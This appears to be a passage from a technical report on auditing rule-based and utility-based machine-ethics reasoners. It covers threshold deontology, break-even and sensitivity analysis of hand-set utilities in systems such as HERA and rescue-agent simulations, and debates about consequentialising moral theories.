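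Many philosophers find absolute rules implausible when the stakes are high enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* uses the example of torturing an innocent person to save others from a hidden nuclear device. Threshold deontologists hold that the ban on torture applies until the consequences become bad enough, after which consequences decide. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, torture is forbidden to save two people but permissible to save a thousand. The threshold is the same for every rule in the simple version of this view, but in the sliding-scale version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

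The entry lists several objections, and most of them become practical problems in a program:

- Why a thousand lives, and not 900 or 2,000? Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions, made to save deontology from counterexamples. A programmer has to type in a number anyway.
- Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. Killing one person to save them is forbidden. But an agent that first pulls one more person into danger reaches the threshold, and can then save all 1,000 by the same killing. A program that plans several steps ahead could find this loophole.
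- It is unclear how to reason beyond the threshold. The module might simply add up the consequences from then on, or it might continue to give the agent's own wrongs extra weight.
- The sliding-scale version may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. For example, a ban on killing that gives way at 1,000 lives per person killed is hard to tell apart from a rule that counts each killing by the agent as 1,000 deaths.

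The threshold also controls how often a deontological module disagrees with a utilitarian one. If pushing a man off a bridge would save other people, a utilitarian module that counts lives and permits ties allows it when it saves at least one person. A deontological module with a threshold of 1,000 lives forbids it unless it saves at least 1,000, so the two disagree when the push would save between 1 and 999 people. With a threshold of 100, they disagree only between 1 and 99. The threshold needs a unit too, because 1,000 points means 1,000 lives in a model that scores each death −1, but only ten in a model that scores it −100.

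Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, limit the number of violations instead of the benefit. They train agents to play a survival game in which, for example, killing a harmless creature counts as a violation. An episode is one run of the game, and its score is

u = σ(12 × (k + 0.5 − v)) × R − ρ × v

where R is the reward from the game, v the number of violations, k the number allowed and ρ a charge for each violation. The function σ is close to 1 while the agent stays within its budget and close to 0 once it exceeds it, so the game reward counts only while the agent keeps to the limit. Singh and colleagues describe all these moral parameters as "stated, visible, and hand-chosen", which is more than most designers do.

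Enough game reward can still overcome this limit. The 12 in the formula looks like a technical setting, but it determines how much reward is needed to outweigh an extra killing. By this reference's calculation, with k and ρ both at 1, an episode with one violation and 20 points of game reward scores about 19. An episode with two violations would need about 8,500 points to score higher, or about 156 if the 12 were a 4.

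Singh and colleagues also show that it matters whether a limit applies to each episode or to the average. They compared agents with similar average game rewards. In the worst tenth of episodes, the agent with a budget of one violation per episode averaged 1.04 violations, compared with 1.14 for an agent limited to one violation on average and 2.20 for one trained on a weighted sum. A limit on the average lets good episodes offset bad ones, which doesn't help the creatures harmed in the bad ones. But a budget also permits violations, and Singh and colleagues deliberately set ρ below the roughly 2.5 points that a killing earns so that agents would use their allowance.

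### The search-and-rescue agents

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a case in which a cut-off may matter more than the utilities. It simulates a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, one of whom a user has assigned to the vehicle. The vehicle can carry two people and has to deliver them to a safe haven. It must reach each victim within 45 time units, and it can enter hazard zones, though this violates a norm. On the way to the assigned victim, some agents may stop for others within a radius of five cells.

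Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five agents on the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with a penalty of five extra time units for entering a hazard cell and once without it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Assigned rescues completed, with penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | pursues only the assigned victim | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | also stops for others if that raises utility | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
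| Deontic | pursues only the assigned victim and avoids hazards | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | stops for others and avoids hazards | low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | the same, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued the most people on average when there was a penalty. Without one, it rescued 1.54 people per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The three agents that avoid hazards never violated the norm.

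The utilitarian agent calculates utility as

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

and accepts a detour if U would be higher after picking up the new victim than it is now. A tie leaves the original plan in place. When can a detour fail this test? The answer here is this reference's own calculation from the printed rules.

Picking someone up adds 50 points, and each step outside the hazard zones subtracts 1. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't specify how they measure the radius. If the vehicle moves horizontally or vertically, a victim within the radius is at most 5, 7 or 10 steps away, depending on whether the radius is measured in steps, in a straight line or as a square. The detour therefore gains at least 40 points, unless hazards force the vehicle to go a long way round. Without a radius, the longest direct trip on the grid is 38 steps, which still leaves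 a gain of 12 points.

Hazards rarely change this. If each hazard cell adds one point of exposure, entering one lowers the score by 7 points, including the time penalty. A trip of up to ten steps then fails the test only if it crosses at least seven hazard cells. Without the time penalty, no trip of that length can fail.

That leaves deaths, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't explain how the projection counts them. But the projection ends when the vehicle picks up the new victim, and all the victims have the same deadline, so if the new victim is still alive then, everyone else waiting is too. The 100 points for a rescue don't affect the test either, because nobody reaches the safe haven before the projection ends.

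In practice, then, the utilitarian agent picks up almost anyone within five cells if it has room. Its poor record on assigned rescues is better evidence against considering only the next pick-up than against utilitarianism, though Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute it to the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. In their own illustration, the agent stops for Sheila, and John, the assigned victim, dies as a result. A utilitarian agent that projected the whole mission would have counted his death.

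The utilitarian-deontic agent has the same problem. Under the printed rules, both agents consider only victims outside the hazard zones and apply the same utility test, so they are willing to stop for the same victims and differ only in their routes. The dutiful agent does better with the same weights because it has to check whether it can still reach the assigned victim in time and is allowed only one detour per mission. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two rules.

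The time penalty for hazards changes some of the rankings. The deontic agent completes more assigned rescues than the amoral one with the penalty but fewer without it, and the utilitarian agent moves from last place to ahead of the utilitarian-deontic one. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the effect of this penalty, but they didn't vary the weights or the radius. In a repeat of the experiment, the radius would be the better one to vary first, because for a hazard-free detour of up to ten steps, any value above 10 for carrying a victim gives the same decision as 50.

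## Measure how far the utilities can move before the verdict changes

In the rescue simulation, the 50 points for carrying a victim could fall almost to 10 without changing the decision on any short, hazard-free detour. That 10 is a break-even value, the value at which the verdict changes if all other inputs stay fixed. Break-even values can end arguments about numbers, because two people who can't agree whether a figure should be 20 or 50 may both be sure that it is above 10.

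A full test has four steps, and an auditor can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

1. Find the break-even value of each number on its own, and check whether it lies inside the admissible range.
2. Let all the numbers vary together within their ranges, and look for the combination that is worst for the verdict.
3. Find the smallest overall change that reverses the verdict.
4. If some admissible combinations reverse the verdict, sample from the range to see how common they are.

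These steps use methods from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options when objectives compete. Rios Insua (1990), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Multi-objective Decision Making*, starts from the problem that the standard theory assumes precise judgments, while real decision makers often give partial or doubtful ones. French and Rios Insua (1991) note that a sensitivity analysis can identify the judgments that matter most to the choice and so deserve the most careful revision. A designer can't defend thirty stipulated utilities equally well, but concentrating on the ones that matter most is usually enough.

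The calculations in this section are this report's own unless credited to a source. Those for the trolley, the boat and the lie use the numbers Lindner and colleagues published for HERA and concern its utilitarian module.

### One number at a time

In the trolley model, throwing the switch totals 4 and refraining totals −4, so the margin is 8. Each number counts towards only one option, so changing any one of them by 8 in the direction that narrows the margin produces a tie. For example, the options tie if the utility of the death on the sidetrack drops from −1 to −9.

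By the same arithmetic, the utility of the five dying can rise from −5 to +3, which would make their deaths a good thing, without ruling out throwing the switch. This is possible because the model stores the utility of their survival separately, at +5. It makes more sense to change the utilities of death and survival together, and the options then tie when the one life counts 5, as in the earlier example.

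In the boat model, no change to the −1 assigned to the biggest person would alter the verdict, because he dies under both options. The options would tie only if the value of the three other lives fell from 3 to 0.

For the lie, let c be the cost of the false belief, which HERA sets at 1. Lying leaves Mr. Smith deceived but healthy, for a total of 5 − c. Honesty leaves him unhealthy, for a total of −5. Lying is permissible when

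5 − c ≥ −5, which means c ≤ 10.

If a designer also scored the absence of a false belief, at +c, honesty would total c − 5. Lying would then be permissible when

5 − c ≥ c − 5, which means c ≤ 5.

These two answers state the same condition in different units, although they appear to disagree about how bad deception is. Being healthy rather than unhealthy adds 10 points in both versions. Being deceived rather than undeceived subtracts c points in the first version and 2c in the second. In both, the module permits the lie as long as deception subtracts no more than the full health benefit adds. One could ask Mr. Smith's family whether the deception would outweigh the health benefit, but not, sensibly, whether the false belief should be −1 or −2.

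The break-even value also depends on facts that the model treats as certain. Suppose Mr. Smith gets healthy 8 times in 10 after the lie and 3 times in 10 after honest encouragement. The lie then improves his chances by only 0.5, so under expected utility the limit on c falls from 10 to 5. *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory* (Rios Insua, Martin and colleagues, 1997) proposes varying the probabilities as well as the utilities. For this lie, an auditor might learn more by asking a physiotherapist how often honest encouragement works than by further debating the value of true beliefs.

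### All the numbers at once

Testing numbers singly can miss a reversal that needs two small errors in the same direction. To test them together, list every scored outcome and write its utilities as a vector u. Then describe each option by an outcome vector, with a 1 for every outcome that holds and a 0 for every outcome that doesn't. For the trolley:

| Outcome | Utility | Throw | Refrain | Difference | Utility × difference |
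|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one dies | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The one does not die | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The five die | −5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +5 |
| The five do not die | +5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +5 |

The margin is the utility vector times the difference between the two outcome vectors:

margin = u · (x − y) = −1 − 1 + 5 + 5 = 8

Now suppose that every utility may be wrong by up to a proportion r of its size. The worst case for throwing the switch is that each term in its favour shrinks by r and each term against it grows by r. Every term then takes r times its own size off the margin, whatever its sign, so what remains is

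margin − r × (sum of the absolute terms).

This reaches zero, a tie, when

r = margin ÷ (sum of the absolute terms).

For the trolley, r is 8/12, or 0.67. At that point the one life counts 1.67 and the five lives together also count 1.67.

| | Trolley | Lie | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum of absolute terms | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Smallest uniform relative error that produces a tie | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 |
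| Smallest uniform error in points | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Terms in favour ÷ terms against | 5 | 10 | no terms against |

In the boat case, the big man dies either way, so the utilities of the two options differ only by the value assigned to the three lives. An error of 1 (100%) reduces that value to 0, and the options tie. Refraining would win only if the value changed sign, making the survival of the three worse than their deaths.

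The margin alone would have ranked the boat verdict as the least secure of the three. The margin also grows tenfold if a designer multiplies every utility by ten, while the relative error stays the same. The fourth row instead moves every relevant number by the same number of points, and this measure doesn't distinguish the lie verdict from the boat verdict. The smallest change that would reverse a verdict therefore means little unless the auditor says how it is measured.

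#### More than two options

With several options, the best option's closest rival on points may not be the first to overtake it. In Berreby and colleagues' case of the doctor with three treatments, where the good is helpfulness, Gamma scores 20, Beta 5 and Alpha −5. Suppose a death counts k times as much as a cure. The totals are then:

- Gamma: 50 − 30k
- Beta: 30 − 25k
- Alpha: 15 − 20k

Alpha ties with Gamma at k = 3.5, where both are at −55 and Beta is at −57.5. Beta starts in second place but would not tie with Gamma until k = 4, and it never wins at any k. So an auditor has to calculate the smallest reversing change for every rival, not just the runner-up.

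#### Numbers that move together

The uniform error lets each number vary independently, although the numbers in a model are often linked. In the ranges given earlier, the penalty is 1 to 6 points for one death and 3 to 10 for five. If survival earns as many points as death would lose, the margin for throwing the switch is twice the difference between the five-death penalty and the one-death penalty. At worst, the penalty is 6 for one death and 3 for five, so the margin is −6 and the verdict reverses.

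With the ranges unchanged, the worst case is a tie if the designer requires only that five deaths be at least as bad as one. If the designer requires every life to count the same, five deaths are exactly five times as bad as one, and the margin never drops below 8.

Finding the worst combination under such conditions is a linear programme, which minimises a sum subject to limits that are also sums. A standard solver does this quickly, with one run for each rival option. The framework that Rios Insua and French developed also varies all the parameters at once, and computation was at first an obstacle. *Mathematical programming approaches to sensitivity calculations in decision analysis* (1992) reports that the framework required "very many" mathematical programmes, and turns to parallel computing. In *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making*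 (2001), Proll, Salhi and Rios Insua were still looking for ways to reduce the computation, because people at a decision conference want results almost immediately. Models the size of HERA's, with two options and a handful of numbers, can be solved by hand.

### Why 0.67 and 0.82 mislead

The trolley verdict is more robust than the verdict on the lie, even though the table shows that the lie's utilities can be 82% wrong before the verdict changes and the trolley's only 67%.

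The trolley utilities are all measured in lives, so if −1 is the wrong value for one death, −5 is wrong for five deaths by the same proportion. Doubling or halving the value of a life changes the margin to 16 or 4 but doesn't change the verdict. The tie at 0.67 occurs only if the person on the sidetrack is valued five times as highly as each person on the main track. A designer who counts lives equally rules this out, so 0.67 greatly understates how safe the verdict is.

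In the lie example, there is no established way to weigh false belief against health, so the admissible utilities may span several orders of magnitude. An error of 82% is small by comparison, since assigning a disutility of 20 instead of 1 is an error of 1,900%.

If the designer of the lying model scores the absence of a false belief at +1, its terms become −1, −1, +5 and +5, the same as in the trolley model. Both models then have a margin of 8, a sum of 12 and a ratio of 0.67. Their robustness scores are identical, although the trolley model compares lives with lives and the lying model compares an old man's health with his not being deceived.

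Percentages also treat increases and decreases differently. A utility can fall by at most 100% before it changes sign, but it can rise by any amount. The last row of the table avoids this by dividing the total of the terms in favour by the total of the terms against. For the verdict to change, the considerations against throwing the switch would have to grow fivefold relative to those in favour, and those against lying tenfold. These factors are easy to compare with a range of 0.1 to 100, which is too wide for even a tenfold margin to cover.

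The apparent tolerance also depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to both values for the five people, so that their deaths count 5 and their survival 15, leaves the margin at 8 and doesn't change how much anything matters. But the absolute values now add up to 22, so the apparent tolerance falls from 0.67 to 0.36. Combining each outcome with its absence before taking absolute values fixes this. The five lives then contribute +10 and the one life −2 wherever zero is set, and the tolerance is 8/12 again.

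### Sampling, and what a share means

If no admissible combination of utilities reverses the verdict, the auditor doesn't need to sample and can report that the verdict holds throughout the range. The trolley verdict does so as long as every life counts the same. The verdict on lying does not, because a disutility above 10 is hard to rule out, so the auditor might ask what share of the range permits lying.

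Suppose the disutility of the false belief is between 0.1 and 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. It is then equally likely to be between 0.1 and 1, between 1 and 10, or between 10 and 100. Lying is permissible in the first two ranges, or 67% of cases. If the absence of the false belief is also given a utility, lying is permissible only up to a disutility of 5, or in 57% of cases.

Either figure could easily pass for the probability that lying is right, yet both depend on the distribution as much as on the model:

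| How the values are spread | Lying permissible if c ≤ 10 | If c ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from 0.1 to 100, evenly on a log scale | 67% | 57% |
| Cost from 0.01 to 100, evenly on a log scale | 75% | 67% |
| Cost from 0.1 to 1,000, evenly on a log scale | 50% | 42% |
| Cost from 0.1 to 100, evenly on an ordinary scale | 10% | 5% |
| Cost fixed at 1, value of health from 0.05 to 50, evenly on an ordinary scale | 99% | 98% |

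The last two rows cover the same exchange rates between health and false belief. In one, the designer fixes the value of health and spreads out the disutility of the false belief, and in the other, the designer does the reverse. The share goes from 10% to 99%. An even spread on a log scale gives the same share whichever number varies. That is a good reason to prefer it for exchange rates, but it doesn't determine where the range should end. The break-even value is 10 in every row, so any report of a share should include it.

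The difference between 67% and 57% comes from the bookkeeping described earlier. In the second column, the same range applies to a number that measures half the gap between being deceived and not being deceived. If the designer applied the range to the whole gap, both versions would give 67%.

Decision analysts have a well-developed version of this step called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen designed it in *SMAA* (1998) for groups whose members have not stated their preferences. It works out which valuations would make each option the preferred one, without requiring the right weights. Each option gets an acceptability index, which measures the variety of valuations that support it, and a central weight vector, which describes its typical supporter.

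For the lie with the log-scale range, the index would be 67% for lying and 33% for honesty. The central valuations, taken at the middle of each region on the log scale, are more informative. A typical supporter of the lie assigns the false belief a disutility of 1, and a typical opponent assigns it about 32. Relatives or carers can say which of these is closer to their own view.

*SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) also represents uncertain criteria values by probability distributions, which would allow for the chance that the lie fails. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* describes how the method is used to weigh the benefits of medicines against their risks, with rimonabant, telithromycin and warfarin as test cases. The project finds the results easy to interpret but says that implementing the method takes more mathematical and computing knowledge.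 Medicines are a fair comparison with the lie because their benefits and side effects are also rarely measured in the same unit.

When several numbers are uncertain, a program can draw random combinations and count how often each verdict results. Ten thousand draws usually fix a verdict's share to within about one percentage point, but that precision doesn't show that the distribution was sensible. The draws must also respect the links between the numbers. If a program draws the disutility of one death from 1 to 6 and that of five deaths from 3 to 10, evenly and independently, it will forbid throwing the switch in about 13% of cases, all of which treat one death as worse than five. The software documentation by van Valkenhoef points to a companion package that samples weights subject to linear conditions, so a designer can exclude such cases from the start.

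### HERA's own treatment of uncertain values

An extension of HERA already does something close to this kind of sampling by having the robot assign probabilities to several models. Lindner and colleagues define the robot's belief in an action's permissibility as the total probability of the models in which a given principle permits the action. If the utilitarian module permits an action in two models with probabilities of 0.16 and 0.64, the robot's belief in its permissibility is 0.80.

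The robot described earlier, which learns whether cakes and deaths are good, is their version of the "cake or death" problem, which they credit to Armstrong. Across its four models, the published beliefs develop like this:

| Belief that the action is permissible (bake / kill) | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
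| After condemnation of a death | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.36 |

The two beliefs needn't add up to 1, because a principle can permit both actions in the same model. At the end all three principles favour baking. Lindner and colleagues highlight the middle row, where the praise leaves the utilitarian belief unchanged. A utilitarian who learns that cakes are good can't yet conclude that they should bake one, because killing might be even better. They suggest that researchers could test whether human utilitarians find the first observation less informative.

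That prediction depends on the fixed sizes of 1 for a cake and 3 for the deaths, since the four models vary only the signs. If a cake's utility had size 4, the utilitarian module would permit baking in exactly the models where cakes are good. Its belief in baking would rise to 0.80 after the praise, and the condemnation would then be the observation that leaves it unchanged.

The signs that vary are also an odd choice for an audit, since hardly anyone doubts that killing three people is bad. Without the two models in which deaths are good, the utilitarian belief in baking is 1 from the start, so all of the utilitarian uncertainty came from values that no admissible range would include. The example does work for Lindner and colleagues' purpose, which is to illustrate how a robot learns. In an earlier version by Abel and colleagues, the agent can first ask a companion what is ethical, and it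 learns to ask and then do whichever action the answer favours. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make the related objection that this set-up makes killing the three people morally right whenever the hidden utility function rewards it.

The definition of belief in permissibility would work just as well for sizes. A designer could give the care robot five equally likely models of the lie, with the false belief at −1, −3, −10, −30 and −100. The utilitarian module permits lying in the first three, so its belief is 0.60, or 0.40 if the absence of the false belief counts too. (The double-effect module forbids the lie in all five.)

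But the robot couldn't improve on that 0.60 by watching people, because HERA's learning rule uses only whether a thing is good or bad. A false belief is bad in all five models, so each gives the same probability that someone will condemn it, and the models' own probabilities stay at 0.2 however often the robot hears it condemned. To learn the sizes of the utilities, the robot would need to observe trade-offs, such as a patient accepting a white lie for a small benefit.

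### Has anyone tested an ethical reasoner this way?

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applies these methods to a multi-theory reasoner, but the search was not exhaustive. The rescue simulation by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues is a partial example. They ran it with and without the penalty for hazards, which tests one input at two values.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, also worry about hand-set numbers, in this case the rewards that programmers use to train agents by trial and error. They propose mathematical models as a better basis for the rewards, and report that the modelled rewards were more consistent than their hand-programmed ones and outperformed them. Their approach replaces the hand-set numbers but doesn't establish how far the new ones could move before the verdict changes.

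In Kolker and colleagues' example about lost insulin, act utilitarianism assigns a death a utility of −10. If a theory scores only deaths, replacing the −10 with −1 or −1,000 multiplies every total by the same amount and changes no ranking. However, their planner treats two utilities as consistent if they differ by less than a small constant, and that constant stays the same when the utilities are rescaled. An auditor would do better to vary the constant relative to the −10 than to vary the −10 alone.

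### Solving for the number

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez Aguilar (2021) do calculate break-even values for ethical agents, though as a design tool. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, they work with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. The agent receives one reward for its own task and another for ethical conduct, and a weight w determines how much the ethical reward counts. Researchers usually pick w by hand. Rodriguez-Soto and his coauthors instead specify which behaviour is ethical, then calculate how large w has to be for the agent to learn it.

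Their example is a small game about civility. The agent wants to reach its destination, earning 20 points for being there and losing 1 whenever it is not. Rubbish blocks its way. It loses 10 ethical points for throwing the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 for pushing it into a bin. Three ways of behaving can come out on top for some weight:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Ethical penalty | Ethical bonus | Best when w is |
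|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

(The bonus for using the bin is 2.4 and not 10 because the agent discounts rewards that come later.) The total for each behaviour is its task reward plus w times its ethical points. Using the bin beats ignoring it when

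0.59 + 2.4w > 2.27, which means w > 0.7.

Rodriguez-Soto and his coauthors prove that a large enough weight always exists, provided that at least one available behaviour fully satisfies the ethical requirements. Their algorithm keeps only the behaviours that are best for some weight, a set known as the convex hull, and finds the weight at which the ethical behaviour becomes better than the rest. The doctor's treatment Beta, which is not best at any k, would not be in that set. The researchers then set w at 0.71, and the agent learned to use the bin.

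The minimum weight of 0.7 depends on the scale of the ethical rewards, so it doesn't measure how much ethics matters in the game. If the designers had set those rewards at 1 and −1, the minimum would have been 7. Either way, putting rubbish in a bin is worth about 7 points after weighting, compared with 20 for being at the destination. The designers also chose the 20, and changing it would change the minimum weight.

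The verdict is most sensitive to errors in the utilities at the smallest sufficient weight. At 0.71, using the bin wins by 0.024, and the formula for uniform relative error gives a tolerance of 0.024/3.384, or about 0.7%. This small margin does no harm in a game small enough for the program to calculate the values exactly. Where the values are estimates, a designer could choose a larger weight, since every weight above 0.7 favours the bin. At 1.4, the task advantage of ignoring the bin could double before the verdict changed.

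*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programming to extend the approach to several values ranked by priority. Its example is a self-driving car that balances safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). The car's ethical behaviour depends on how the values are ranked, so the designer's hardest choice is now the ranking rather than the size of a weight.

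Knoks and Slavkovik object that achievement belongs to self-interest, not morality, so ranking it above a moral value trains the agent to act less morally at times. They also point out that a single ranking fixes the relative importance of values in every situation, whereas most philosophers think it varies. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, but in another situation the child's welfare might matter less than the promise. The same caution applies to break-even values. A limit of 10 on the disutility of deceiving Mr. Smith about a junkyard can't simply be applied to a lie about his diagnosis, even if a designer gives both false beliefs the same −1.

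## Decide whether a disagreement between modules is a conflict of theories

Whether the modules disagree about the lie to Mr. Smith depends on how much the deception harms him. The utilitarian module permits the lie up to the break-even harm of 10, while the double-effect module forbids it for any harm above 0. The verdicts below are this report's own calculations from HERA's definitions.

| Cost of the false belief | Utilitarian | Double effect | Do they disagree? |
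|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permissible | permissible | no |
| above 0, up to and including 10 | permissible | forbidden | yes |
| above 10 | forbidden | forbidden | no |

A disagreement is robust if the two verdicts differ for every admissible utility assignment, and conditional if they differ for only some. The only defensible limit on the utility of the false belief seemed to be that it is 0 or below. It could therefore be 0, -3 or -300, so this disagreement is conditional.

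A claim of robustness means little unless the range is stated, because changing the range can change the label while the program and the theories stay the same. If a survey of patients and carers showed that the cost lies between 1 and 8, the disagreement would become robust. A designer who admits only the published numbers makes every disagreement robust, because the range then contains a single assignment.

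A disagreement that persists over a wide range of utility numbers can still come from a modelling choice. In the smart home, the modules would have disagreed about the evacuation at any sensible cost for electricity, because the designers had attached that cost to the lights themselves. An auditor who varied only the size of the cost would not have found the problem.

### Agreement can be an accident too

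If the designer assigns the false belief a utility of −12, both modules forbid the lie, and a log of their verdicts shows agreement. But the utilitarian module forbids it only because of the total. If exercise did Mr. Smith more good, so that health counted +8 and its absence −8, lying would total −4 and honesty −8. The utilitarian module would then permit the lie, while double effect would still forbid it.

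This weakens one of Lindner and colleagues' reasons for using several theories, that a plan which passes several tests is likely to be acceptable to more people. Agreement supports a plan much better if it holds when the numbers change. In the trolley case, the agreement about throwing the switch holds under most changes, but not if the two sides tie or if survival is scored as zero.

### Could the right numbers turn every theory into consequentialism?

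A designer who wants the utilitarian module to classify the lie as wrong can raise the disutility of the false belief to 11. Philosophers call the general version of this trick consequentialising. They take a theory that seems opposed to consequentialism and construct a ranking of outcomes under which "bring about the best outcome" gives the same verdicts as that theory.

James Dreier described in 1993 how to recast a rival theory as a form of consequentialism, by building the features of an action that the rival theory considers relevant into the action's consequences. *Going Algorithmic*, a book chapter on such projects, explains that this requires a broad notion of a consequence. If a robot lies, one consequence is that the robot has lied, and a ranking can count that fact against the outcome even if nobody is worse off. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, argues that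 a consequentialist theory can match any plausible non-consequentialist theory in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes an almost mechanical procedure that ranks the outcome of every act the target theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids. The ranking reproduces the theory's verdicts because it is built from them.

If some other set of values would always have made the utilitarian module agree with the double-effect module, a critic can say that an auditor never observes a conflict of theories, only a dispute about what to value and by how much. A single case can't refute this claim, and in the lying case a value of 11 is enough to make the utilitarian module agree.

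### What no ranking can match

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that the trick has limits. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if exactly one ranking of possible worlds fits it. The ranking can contain ties, but it must compare every pair of worlds, and the theory must always permit the best available worlds and forbid the rest. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions. The examples from programs in the last column come from this reference, not from Brown.

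| Condition | What it requires | A view that breaks it | A program that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | the same worlds are right whoever is choosing | you must not violate a right yourself, even to prevent two violations by others | rescue vehicles that must each put their own assigned victim first |
| No moral dilemmas | at least one option is right | absolute rights that an agent sometimes can't help violating | HERA's double effect, when every option is bad |
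| Dominance | if x is right and y wrong in one choice, y is never right while x is available | it is enough to come close to the best | a utilitarian module with a tolerance; HERA's Pareto module |

The last two conditions produce a ranking. One world counts as at least as good as another if the theory permits choosing it when those two are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, the theory permits at least one of each pair, so any two worlds can be compared. The ranking also can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, then by dominance each would be wrong when all three were available, and that would be a dilemma. Agent neutrality then ensures that the same ranking works for everybody.

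Tolerances break dominance because removing the best option can make a worse option permissible alongside a better one, as in the earlier example. Brown illustrates this with a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available well-being. No fixed ranking gives such verdicts, so a module that most programmers would call utilitarian with a small tolerance isn't consequentialist by Brown's definition.

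Brown also shows that a theory which forbids only Pareto-inferior options violates the condition, and HERA's Pareto module violates it in the same way. Suppose a household robot can feed the cat and water the plants, just feed the cat, or post a letter, and that each completed job is a good consequence. Posting the letter is permissible, but just feeding the cat is forbidden because the robot could also water the plants. If watering becomes impossible, either feeding the cat or posting the letter is permissible.

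In one of the four models that Lindner and colleagues use for the robot that is unsure about cakes and deaths, both are bad, and the double-effect module forbids both baking and killing. The encyclopedia entry reports two replies to dilemmas like this. Dreier holds that a theory that allows them is implausible, so nobody needs to match it. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking in which every option is outranked by another, but Brown excludes circles by requiring rankings to be transitive. A circle wouldn't help in the cake model anyway, because with only two options each would have to outrank the other.

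Agent neutrality is the most disputed of the three conditions. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep his promise. *Going Algorithmic* points out that giving Abe's promise extra weight in a shared ranking doesn't help, because others would then have to break their promises to protect his. Consequentialisers usually give each person a separate ranking, in which that person's own broken promises count for more. Brown replies that this gives up the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise.

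Despite these limits, the objection from consequentialising still applies to the lie, as it does to the trolley and the boat. HERA's double-effect module evaluates each option without comparing it with the others, so by this reference's reading it can't violate dominance. As long as the module permits at least one option, its verdicts match a ranking with two levels, permitted and forbidden.

### Does matching the verdicts matter?

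Some consequentialisers think that two theories with the same verdicts are one theory in two notations, much as 100 °C and 212 °F are one temperature. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, grants for the sake of argument that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, but denies that this makes them the same theory. Moral theories also explain why acts are right or wrong, and two theories can give the same verdict for different reasons. Schroeder therefore advises caution about formal models, in fields such as economics and decision theory, that represent non-consequentialist theories in consequentialist form. The same caution seems sensible when a programmer encodes a prohibition as a large negative number.

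The trick also works in the other direction. The encyclopedia entry shows how to "Kantianise" utilitarianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. If matching verdicts proved that double effect is a form of consequentialism, a similar construction would prove that utilitarianism is a form of Kantian ethics.

Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that even the standard theories of Kant and Aristotle can't be matched. On this account, the ranking can leave out features those theories treat as relevant, and its verdicts then differ from theirs.

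For an auditor, the most useful reply concerns the order of explanation. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued that if a broken promise is bad, that is because breaking promises is wrong. Some utilities can be explained the same way. If a designer sets the false belief at −11 because relatives said that being deceived would hurt Mr. Smith that much, the number is an input to the utilitarian module. If the designer chose −11 because lying is wrong and a smaller penalty would have permitted the lie, the module only repeats a verdict the designer had already reached.

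Some consequentialisers accept a restriction of this kind. The encyclopedia calls them "earnest" because they want to hold the resulting theory, not just show that it can be written down. They start from separate judgments about which outcomes a person ought to prefer instead of deriving the ranking from the verdicts, and they may have to give up some of the verdicts they hoped to match.

### Change the cause and keep the outcomes

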